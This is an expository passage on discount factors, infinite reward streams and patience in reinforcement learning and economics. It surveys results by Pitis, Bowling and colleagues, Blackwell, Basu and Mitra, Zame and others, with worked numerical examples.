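Dynamic consistency is a form of time consistency, and it plays the part that risk independence and stationarity play for Epstein. The same argument about zero and unit gives

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

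Here the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy Π. The next state is s′, and E is the average over possible next states. No axiom relates the change of unit after one action to the change after another, so the discount factor Γ can vary with the action and the state.

Pitis's main example shows that a fixed factor can fail. An agent walks forever along a cliff that has three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it cannot climb back up.

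| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step and then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle path at once and then to the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step and then do the same | 60 |

Suppose that γ is 0.9 everywhere. One step along the middle path turns a plan worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Similarly, the reward for a step along the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Taking the middle path forever is then worth −20 and taking the high path forever is worth −30, so the model reverses the agent's preference between them. The same happens for any other γ below 1, because the two rewards are 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, and the first is always larger.

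A variable factor fits every number in the table. In one solution, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so walking there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and a step on the low path has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.9.

The errors from a fixed factor are limited. Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function ranks the agent's best policy first and gives it the correct utility. On the cliff, the best policy is to get down to the low path as fast as possible, and an agent with γ = 0.9 and the rewards above would do that. Someone who only watches agents follow their best policies therefore cannot tell whether the factor is fixed or variable. The errors appear when the best policy is unavailable. If a rockfall closed the low path, the agent with the fixed factor would jump from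 the high path, whose true utility is 50, to the middle path, whose true utility is 0.

The factor can even exceed 1 in places. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half of the time, and that the factor for a step on the high path is 1.2. If it never slipped, its total would grow without limit. But it will almost certainly slip at some point, and if it then goes straight to the low path, its utility U satisfies

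U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5.

Epstein's argument excludes this case because his agent has to rank every stream, including one that repeats the same outcome forever. Pitis objects, with good reason, that a chess player has no need to evaluate an endless repetition of the same opening pawn move. Koopmans's theorem has the same difficulty with "Thai food after Italian food" every night forever. But Pitis's own framework also relies on hypothetical choices. An agent on the high path never gets to choose between prospects that start on the middle path and prospects that start on the high one, so Pitis imagines a designer choosing for it before knowing where it will start.

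### Preferences over finite histories

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed what he called the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues set out what has to be true of an agent's goals for this to hold. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories of every length and satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They add one condition, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take any single step t, made up of an observation and an action, and any two histories A and B. Write (t, A) for the history in which t comes first and A follows. The condition requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

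- (t, A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- (t, B) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between A and B, and the agent does not mind which of the two histories t delays. If γ(t) is below 1, putting t in front of both histories shrinks the difference in their value to γ(t) times its original size.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the condition becomes u(t, A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so u(t) is the reward for t and γ(t) is its discount factor. The condition assumes the discount factor from the start, but Bowling and colleagues show that if γ(t) could be any positive number, the condition would be equivalent to a plainer one, that putting the same step in front of two lotteries never changes their ranking. They add only the requirement that γ(t) be at most 1 to this familiar kind of separability.

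Some common goals violate the older axioms instead. Suppose a delivery robot has to deliver as many parcels as possible without using more battery charge, on average, than it gains. Plan A delivers one parcel and breaks even on charge, plan B delivers three and loses one unit, and plan C delivers none and gains one unit. The robot should prefer A to B, because B loses charge. But a coin toss between B and C breaks even on average and delivers an average of 1.5 parcels, while a toss between A and C delivers an average of 0.5. The robot should therefore prefer the toss with B to the toss with A, even though it prefers A to B, and this violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such constrained objectives do not always fit their account of goals, though an engineer could as easily conclude that the account is too narrow.

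Their theorem covers only finite histories. To compare policies that never stop, they consider only the first n steps of each. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its first n steps are at least as good as the other's. The rule does not require later rewards to count for less, so it also works when every γ(t) is 1, but it cannot compare every pair of policies. For example, if one policy's running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another's goes 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead.

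The conditions of Bowling and colleagues, like Peitler's, yield a sum of rewards without an infinite horizon. The agent has to rank histories of different lengths, but it never has to value an infinite one.

### Two discount factors in one agent

Even if every individual maximises a discounted sum, an agent that acts for several of them may be unable to do so. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either works or plays. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each day of play, with a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for each day of work, with a factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

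| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and plays again. It postpones work every day and so ends up with the worst of the four plans. (An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can also procrastinate, but for a different reason.) The two objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

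Each objective satisfies stationarity, but their sum does not. Today, the agent gives tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9. When tomorrow comes, it gives both a weight of 1, so play counts for more relative to work than it did the day before.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He requires the combined agent to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. One step later, the future part of this sum is w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Time consistency requires both expressions to rank plans the same way. If the individuals may have any preferences of the standard form, this happens only when γ₁ = γ₂.

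He fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. On the second day of the example, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The rewards now depend on history, but the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. If these numbers are added to the description of the state, as the waiting time of the mail was for the office robot, the rewards again depend only on the present state and action.

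The repaired agent is bound by what it wanted on the first day. Pitis regards this as a serious drawback when preferences change or when later days stand for later generations, and he suggests letting the weights drift back towards current preferences. He tries this on a version of the example in which the agent's taste for daily play gives way, over ten steps, to a taste for occasional play. With full commitment to the first day's plan, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With slow drift, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, for a value of 3.105. With no commitment, it plays for five steps before settling into the same pattern, for a value of 2.635. Slow drift gives up some time consistency but loses only 0.095 by the first day's standards.

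### Goals about an endless future

Some goals concern an infinite history as a whole. An owner may want a robot to reach the charging station eventually, or never to enter the stairwell. Computer scientists write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The agent tries to maximise the probability that its history meets the goal. Its utility is 1 for a history that does and 0 for any other, which is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

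For each of these goals, observation can prove at most one of success and failure. If the robot reaches the charging station on day 12, it has permanently met the first goal, but if it hasn't arrived after a million days, it may still arrive later. For "never enter the stairwell", a single visit proves failure, but no finite period of staying out proves success. Observation can't prove either for "eventually stay upright forever", because a robot that has stood for a year may still fall, and one that has fallen may get up and never fall again.

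These goals violate the horizon continuity axiom. Suppose one policy avoids the charging station forever and another goes to it. If the robot follows the first policy for n steps and then switches to the second, it reaches the station however large n is, so the utility is always 1. If it never switches, the utility is 0. The axiom requires the utility to approach 0 as n grows, but it stays at 1. Epstein's continuity assumption fails for the same reason.

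Discounting a reward for arrival can also give the wrong route a higher value. Suppose one route has a 0.9 probability of reaching the charging station in one step and otherwise never reaches it, while another is certain to reach it in 20 steps. The certain route is better if the goal is to reach the station. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.81 and the certain one about 0.12. Raising γ to 0.999 gives the certain route the higher value, but if that route takes 200 steps, the risky one is again worth more.

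The goal of eventually reaching the station can still be expressed as a sum of rewards in the sense of Bowling and colleagues. The step that reaches the station gets a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, and every other step gets a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. The total is then 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it never does, so the problem came only from discounting the steps before arrival.

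*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines the mismatch between temporal-logic goals and discounted rewards when the designer doesn't know the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. It shows that no procedure that works for all such probabilities and leaves the environment unchanged can turn every temporal-logic goal into discounted rewards whose best policies suit the goal. Even if the designer may modify the environment, no procedure can guarantee that a policy with nearly the best reward has nearly the best chance of meeting the goal. This holds even for simple "eventually" and "never" goals.

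### Learning from finitely many samples

Discounting has the practical advantage that an algorithm can guarantee it will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a limited number of trials. This number depends on the size of the environment and on how precise and reliable the result must be. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a temporal-logic goal allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a history meets the goal.

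Their example is a choice between two levers. Each pull of the first lever moves the agent to the goal with probability p, and each pull of the second drops it into a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent knows neither p nor which lever is which. An agent that always pulls the first lever is certain to reach the goal eventually, however small p is, while one that always pulls the second never reaches it.

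The chance of seeing either lever do anything in N pulls is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million pulls and a p of one in a billion, that is about 0.1 per cent, so the agent will almost certainly have to guess. For any number of pulls fixed in advance, a small enough p causes this problem. The goal of never falling into the trap is equally hard to learn.

With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, the right lever would be worth only about one ten-millionth when p is one in a billion, so a wrong guess would barely lower the agent's expected discounted reward. Discounting makes the task learnable by making the agent nearly indifferent to whether it succeeds. That may be a good reason for an engineer to discount, but it doesn't show that an agent is irrational if it cares about reaching the goal, however long it takes.

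Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for "eventually" and "never" goals in general. Both results concern a number of samples fixed in advance, so they leave open whether an algorithm's policies can approach the best one in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) seeks this weaker guarantee for "eventually" goals. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies such goals in a restricted class of environments.

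A designer who knows that p is at least one in a thousand can recover the stronger guarantee, because a few thousand pulls will then almost certainly reveal which lever is which. A deadline also works, because any algorithm can check within 1,000 steps whether the robot has reached the charging station in its first 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues prove that such goals are learnable. The need to learn from limited experience is therefore a reason to discount or to set a deadline, but not to prefer an infinite horizon to a finite one.

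## Adding up rewards without discounting

The practical reasons for discounting do not settle whether a later reward is worth less than an earlier one. Many philosophers and economists hold that a rational agent should have no pure time preference, meaning that it should not care less about a reward merely because it comes later. Such an agent has a discount factor of 1, so the sums it has to compare over an infinite future mostly have no finite value.

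### The dispute over pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that when a person exists cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) quote both in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* and point out that, at a pure discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins now.

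Sidgwick applied the same idea to a single life. He held that a person should give a later moment of her life the same weight as the present one, unless the later moment is less certain. A toothache next year will hurt as much as one today. If she accepts a much worse toothache next year to avoid a mild one today, she will suffer more in total.

This view allows a dollar next year to be worth less than a dollar today. Economists often write the discount rate for consumption as r = ρ + θg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer, and ρ is pure time preference. With ρ = 0, θ = 2 and growth of 1.5 per cent, r is 3 per cent. But the rewards in the model are already utilities, so growth is no reason to discount them.

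Koopmans shared the ethical preference for equal weights, but he thought it was mathematically ruled out, because no utility function over endless consumption paths combines equal weights with the other conditions he considered reasonable. With discounting, distant generations can miss out on a permanently higher level of consumption because it would require too great a sacrifice in the present. Lauwers quotes Koopmans as calling this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" in his Nobel lecture.

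The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted Koopmans's argument and added another. Suppose that only the present generation can make a certain investment, and each unit of income it gives up yields a small benefit in every later period, forever. The total benefit is infinite and the sacrifice is finite, so without discounting, a larger sacrifice is always better, as long as the generation keeps something for itself. Arrow found it morally unacceptable to demand that anyone save so much. Lauwers objects that Arrow's reasoning depends on consumption never falling. If growth gives way to decline, the harm discounting does to later generations may be much more serious.

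Koopmans's conditions allow any discount factor below 1, so even if the mathematical argument succeeds, it supports only slight impatience. Arrow's argument supports heavier discounting, but it depends on a judgement about how much we may ask some people to give up for others. That judgement has less force when the same person makes the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit.

### Infinite totals

Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity. So does any stream whose rewards stay above some fixed positive number, even after a loss of a million at the first step. Other streams have no total. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

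Ramsey avoided the problem in his main argument by adding up shortfalls instead of enjoyments. He assumed that enjoyment had a highest attainable level, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. This works only if some plan approaches Bliss quickly enough for its total shortfall to be finite. A more general solution is to compare two streams without giving either a total.

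### The overtaking criterion

In 1965 the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, under which one stream of rewards is better than another if its running total is higher at every step from some point on. Suppose one stream gives a reward of -10 at the first step and 2 at every later step, while another gives 1 at every step. The first stream is better because its running total equals the second's at the twelfth step and is higher from then on. A single reward of 1 today and a single reward of 1 tomorrow are equally good, because both running totals are 1 from tomorrow on.

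The criterion, like the similar rule of Bowling and colleagues, leaves many pairs of reward streams unranked. For example, it does not rank stream X, which gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 2 at every later odd step, against stream Y, which gives a reward of 2 at every even step.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from X | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward from Y | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
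| X minus Y | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Lead of X so far | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

X leads after every odd step and Y leads after every even step, so neither ever overtakes the other for good.

The agent cannot treat unranked streams as equally good. Suppose X′ is X with a bonus of 0.5 at the first step. X′ is better than X, but its lead over Y alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, so X′ and Y are unranked too. If unranked streams were equally good, X′ and X would both be as good as Y, and therefore as good as each other, which contradicts X′ being better than X.

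The criterion's exact wording also affects how it ranks streams. In a footnote to *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) compares a stream with a reward of 1 followed by zeros to a stream with rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Both total 1, but the first stream's running total is always larger, so the criterion ranks the first higher. This is a form of impatience, which the criterion was supposed to avoid. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, uses a stricter version that requires the lead to stay above some fixed positive amount, which leaves the two streams unranked.

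### Average reward

An agent can also compare streams by their long-run average reward, which is the limit of the running total divided by the number of steps. X and Y both average 1, so they tie. Some streams have no long-run average. For example, if rewards are 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

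The main defect of average reward is that no finite gain or loss changes it, as the earlier stream with a million good years showed. Even an infinite gain may leave the average unchanged if it arrives slowly enough. Suppose an agent receives an extra reward of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. These bonuses add up to an infinite amount, but only 20 of them arrive in the first million steps, and their average per step tends to zero. Under the overtaking criterion, the stream with the bonuses is clearly better.

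The agent can therefore use average reward to rule out every policy with a lower long-run average, but it needs another rule to choose among those that remain.

### Blackwell optimality

Letting γ approach 1 in the discounted sum gives a rule that does count finite losses. A policy is Blackwell optimal, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the choice between a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step for ten steps, the endless stream is better whenever γ is above about 0.933, so choosing it is Blackwell optimal.

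Zame calls the corresponding comparison between two streams the patient limit. It can rank X and Y, which the overtaking criterion cannot. The discounted sum of their differences is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

This is positive for every γ below 1, so X is better, although its advantage shrinks from about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 to about 0.0005 at γ = 0.999.

Zame lists the patient limit among comparisons that treat all time steps alike, but under his definition earlier rewards still have a slight advantage. A reward of 1 today is better than a reward of 1 tomorrow, because 1 is greater than γ for every γ below 1. This advantage only breaks ties. A reward of 1.001 tomorrow is better than a reward of 1 today, because 1.001γ is greater than 1 for every γ above about 0.999.

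Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. For each γ, some best policy chooses actions using only the present state, and there are finitely many such policies. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. From any given starting state, the discounted value of each policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so two policies have equal value either for every γ or for only finitely many γ. Above the largest of these finitely many γ, the ranking of the policies never changes, so a policy that is best there stays best as γ approaches 1.

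In an environment of this kind, a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. If there are infinitely many states, though, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist.

### Waiting for a better reward

Consider an agent that earns nothing while it waits. If it stops after n steps, it receives a reward of n/(n + 1) at every step from then on. How long should it wait?

| Steps waited | Reward per step afterwards | Discounted sum with γ = 0.9 |
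|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 5.40 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0003 |
| Forever | None | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the best wait is three steps. With average reward there is no best wait, because a longer finite wait always gives a higher average, but waiting forever gives nothing. The overtaking criterion also gives no best wait. For example, an agent that waits 11 steps instead of 10 loses 10/11 once, then gains an extra 1/132 per step and recovers the loss after 120 steps.

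There is no Blackwell-optimal policy either, because no single wait is best for every γ above some threshold. After n steps, waiting another step raises the discounted sum as long as (n + 1)² is less than 1/(1 − γ). The best wait is 3 steps when γ is 0.9 and 31 steps when γ is 0.999, and it keeps growing as γ approaches 1.

One response is that the fault lies in the decision problem, not in the agent's preferences. Someone who may name any amount of money below $100, including fractions of a cent, has no best option, even though time and patience play no role in her choice. This doesn't show that her preferences are irrational. She can name an amount very close to $100. Similarly, the waiting agent can stop after 99 steps and get 0.99 per step, and no other policy could average even 0.01 more.

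But the way the agent values the future also contributes. The agent has only two actions at each step, and no reward exceeds 1. The problem arises because the average reward approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, but is 0 if the agent waits forever. Pitis's horizon continuity axiom rules out such jumps in value. An agent with γ = 0.9 avoids the jump because it already values very long waits at almost nothing.

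The jump matters in practice because the agent chooses one step at a time. After 99 steps, it still prefers waiting one more step to stopping, as it did at the start. If it always acts on this preference, it waits forever and gets the worst possible result, without changing its preferences or making a factual mistake. To get any reward, it must eventually stop even though it ranks another policy higher.

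The example therefore shows that "choose the best policy" doesn't fully describe what a patient agent should do, not that patience is irrational. Arrow's investment problem has the same structure, since any sacrifice short of the whole income is worse than a slightly larger one. Discounting gives a definite answer only by changing what the agent wants. If the agent cares equally about all steps, stopping after three gives it 0.75 per step when it could easily have had 0.99.

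### Why no utility function is perfectly patient

Each of these substitutes has a gap or a defect, and economists have proved that no substitute can meet certain combinations of requirements. Their theorems are mostly about generations, but they apply equally to the time steps of one agent. The requirement of equal treatment is called finite anonymity. Under this requirement, swapping the rewards of two steps leaves the stream exactly as good as before, and so does rearranging any finite number of steps, since this can be done by repeated swaps.

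There are several versions of the requirement that more reward is better, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They all apply when one stream is at least as good as another at every step:

- Strong Pareto: it is better overall if it is better at one or more steps.
- Intermediate Pareto: it is better overall if it is better at infinitely many steps.
- Weak Pareto: it is better overall if it is better at every step.

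Finite anonymity is limited to finite rearrangements because allowing infinite ones would make an agent indifferent between very different streams. Lauwers compares a stream in which 99 of every 100 rewards are 1 and the rest are 0 with a stream in which only one of every 100 is 1. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging infinitely many rewards can turn one stream into the other. An agent that was indifferent to every rearrangement would not care whether 99 per cent or 1 per cent of its rewards were 1.

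Even a modest extension of finite anonymity can conflict with other conditions. Suppose an agent is indifferent between these three streams:

- a = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- b = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- c = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Stream b is a with its first two rewards swapped, and c is a with every odd step swapped with the step after it. Both b and c start with 0, so by stationarity, removing that 0 leaves two equally good streams, (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The second stream is a, which is exactly as good as c. So (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) must be exactly as good as c, even though its first reward is larger and the rest are the same. This contradicts strong Pareto.

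Diamond (1965) proved the earliest of the impossibility results in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. He showed that if utility at each step can be any number from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking of streams satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity together. Continuity again rules out jumps in the ranking after small changes, and here the size of a change is the largest difference it makes at any single step. Lauwers considers continuity the most doubtful of these conditions, because it depends on how one measures the distance between streams. For example, if any two different streams count as equally far apart, every ranking is continuous.

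In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that dropping continuity does not help if the agent must have a utility function. They proved that no function that assigns a real number to each stream, with higher numbers for better streams, can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. The proof shows that such a function would need more non-overlapping gaps between utilities than the number line can hold.

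Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be a list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that pays 1 at step n if rₙ is less than p, and 0 otherwise. Let y(p) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to 1. By strong Pareto, y(p) is better than x(p), so there is a gap between their utilities.

Now take a larger number, q. The stream x(q) gives a reward of 1 wherever x(p) does, and also at infinitely many other steps, because there are infinitely many fractions between p and q. If necessary, we can swap two rewards in y(p) to move its extra 1 to one of those steps. The swap doesn't change the utility of y(p), by finite anonymity. But x(q) gives at least as much reward as the rearranged y(p) at every step and more at infinitely many, so it has a higher utility by strong Pareto. The whole gap for p therefore lies below the gap for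 q.

So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, and these fractions are all different. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so a utility function of this kind cannot exist.

The proof needs only rewards of 0 and 1, so making rewards coarser doesn't avoid the problem. The discounted sum avoids it because moving the extra 1 to another step changes the sum. The same streams are also a problem for the overtaking criterion, since the running total of x(q) eventually exceeds that of y(p) by any given amount. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) proved that no numerical function preserves that criterion.

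An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over all these streams has a numerical utility for each stream. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, it must either care about the order of some finite set of rewards or sometimes fail to prefer a stream that is better than another at one step and no worse at any other. Koopmans was therefore right that an agent with a utility function over all the streams cannot both be perfectly patient and always prefer more reward.

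### A ranking that nobody can describe

An agent could have a complete ranking without a utility function. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. He started from a rule that a patient agent would accept: one stream is at least as good as another if some finite rearrangement of it is at least as good at every step. This rule leaves most pairs unranked, including X and Y. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 implies that all the missing comparisons can be filled in without contradicting the rule or losing transitivity.

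Szpilrajn's theorem does not provide a way to make those comparisons. It relies on the axiom of choice, which states that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. Different ways of filling the gaps give different rankings, so the theorem does not determine whether Svensson's ranking puts X above Y.

Zame showed that this is unavoidable. He assumed that rewards can be any number from 0 to 1 and that the ranking is complete, transitive and finitely anonymous, but he needed only weak Pareto. Any such ranking is non-measurable, which means that if we draw two streams at random, the event that the first is at least as good as the second has no well-defined probability. Robert Solovay had constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. A weaker choice axiom, which suffices for almost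 all of economics, holds in that model, so the weaker axiom is not enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Zame also showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, even with the full axiom of choice.

Lauwers reached a similar conclusion for streams of zeros and ones. He showed that a complete, transitive and finitely anonymous ranking that satisfies intermediate Pareto would yield a non-Ramsey set, another object whose existence requires the axiom of choice. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Lauwers concludes that such a ranking can be proved to exist, but that nobody will ever be able to describe one explicitly.

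Zame also claimed that a perfectly patient ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) refuted this by slightly changing Svensson's construction to produce a ranking with almost no ties. In his proof, Zame had wrongly inferred that the union of two sets contains no measurable part of positive size because neither set does. The error doesn't affect his other theorems. A perfectly patient ranking can therefore place one stream above the other in almost every pair, but nobody can state a rule for determining which one ranks higher.

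A weaker Pareto condition sometimes permits an explicit rule. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) requires one stream to rank above another if it is no worse at any step and better at all but finitely many. A numerical utility function can satisfy both this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the set of possible rewards contains no sequence that rises forever in one direction and falls forever in the other, as the integers do. Such a function therefore exists when the possible rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not when they are all the numbers from 0 to 1.

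When the possible rewards are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the function they construct gives a higher rank to the stream in which the lowest reward occurs less often. If there is a tie, it compares how often the next lowest reward occurs. The function satisfies stationarity, but rearranging a stream never changes its rank. It therefore ranks a stream with 99 per cent good days the same as one with 1 per cent, so few patient agents would want to use it.

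These theorems are less of a problem for an agent that doesn't need to compare every possible stream. A robot with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and it can find that policy without ranking streams it could never produce. Lauwers recommends accepting incomplete rankings as the starting point. The drawback for a theory of rational choice is that the agent may sometimes face two options, like X and Y, that its ranking does not compare.

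### Generations and the steps of one life

Zame points out that the same mathematics describes a perfectly patient agent and a planner who treats all generations equally. For the agent, strong Pareto requires preferring more reward to less, and finite anonymity requires indifference to the order in which any finite number of rewards arrive. Every theorem above therefore applies to the agent too.

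The moral argument for equal weights doesn't carry over so easily to a single person's choices about her own life. A government that discounts later lives favours some people over others because of their dates of birth, whereas a person who discounts her own later years takes from herself. Chichilnisky and colleagues stress this distinction and argue that people's impatience about their own lives cannot justify discounting the lives of others. Equally, the unfairness of discounting other people's lives doesn't show that impatience about one's own is irrational, which requires Sidgwick's separate claim about prudence. Chichilnisky and colleagues also argue that Koopmans's original theorem was about a single consumer, so his case for impatience applies more directly to an individual agent than to the ethics of future generations.

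Finite anonymity is also a more demanding condition for one person than for a series of generations. A woman may prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if the two contain the same years in reverse order. She violates finite anonymity, but she doesn't care less about later years, so Sidgwick's argument gives her no reason to change this preference.

### With a last step

If an agent has a fixed, finite number of steps, it can add up its rewards without discounting, and the conflict between patience and the other conditions disappears. The plain sum gives every stream a number, changes only slightly when the rewards change slightly, stays the same under every rearrangement and rises whenever any reward does. Basu and Mitra's proof does not apply here because it requires streams that differ at infinitely many steps. With ten steps and rewards of 0 or 1, the sum takes only 11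 different values, and streams with the same number of ones tie.

The sum also gives a definite answer in the earlier examples, but the answer depends on the number of steps. X's total is 1 higher than Y's if the number is odd and 1 lower if it is even. In the waiting problem, an agent with 100 steps gets its highest total, 81.9, by waiting for 9 of them, while an agent with 10,000 steps does best by waiting for 99.

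## Rewards that grow without limit

The total discounted reward can be infinite even when the discount factor is below 1, if rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Suppose an agent's first reward is 1, its discount factor is 0.9 and each reward is 5 per cent larger than the last. Each discounted reward is then 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the one before, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.945), or about 18.2. If rewards instead grow by 20 per cent per step, each discounted reward is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the one before, and the total is infinite.

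When rewards grow by a factor of g per step, the discounted sum is finite only if γg is below 1. A discount factor of 0.9 can offset growth of up to about 11 per cent per step, while a factor of 0.99 can offset only about 1 per cent. If rewards grow more slowly than exponentially, the sum is finite for any discount factor below 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on have no upper limit, but with a factor of 0.9 their discounted sum is exactly 100.

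Whether the discounted sum is finite depends on how fast utility grows, not how fast consumption grows. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider consumption that grows by a factor of α per step, where consuming c has a utility of cˢ. The sum is then finite exactly when γαˢ is below 1, which for these streams is equivalent to tail robustness. If s is 0.5, consumption growth of 20 per cent raises utility by only about 9.5 per cent per step, and with γ = 0.9 the total is about 71.

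When the condition fails, the agent faces the same problem as with undiscounted sums. With γ = 0.9, rewards that grow by 20 per cent per step and rewards that grow by 30 per cent both have infinite discounted sums.

### A short life with an infinite expected value

Even a life that is certain to end can have an infinite expected value. For example, this happens if an agent receives a reward of 1 at its first step, survives each step with a probability of one half, and the reward doubles each step.

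| Step | Chance of reaching it | Reward | Contribution to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 512 | 1 |

The agent lives for two steps on average, and whenever it dies, its total reward is finite. If it dies after ten steps, for example, the total is 1,023. But every possible step adds 1 to the expected total, so without discounting, the expected total is infinite.

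With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total falls to 10. The 0.5 chance of surviving each step acts as a second discount factor, so if rewards grow by a factor of g per step, the expected total is finite only when 0.9 × 0.5 × g < 1. If g is 2.3, the product is 1.035 and the expected total is infinite again.

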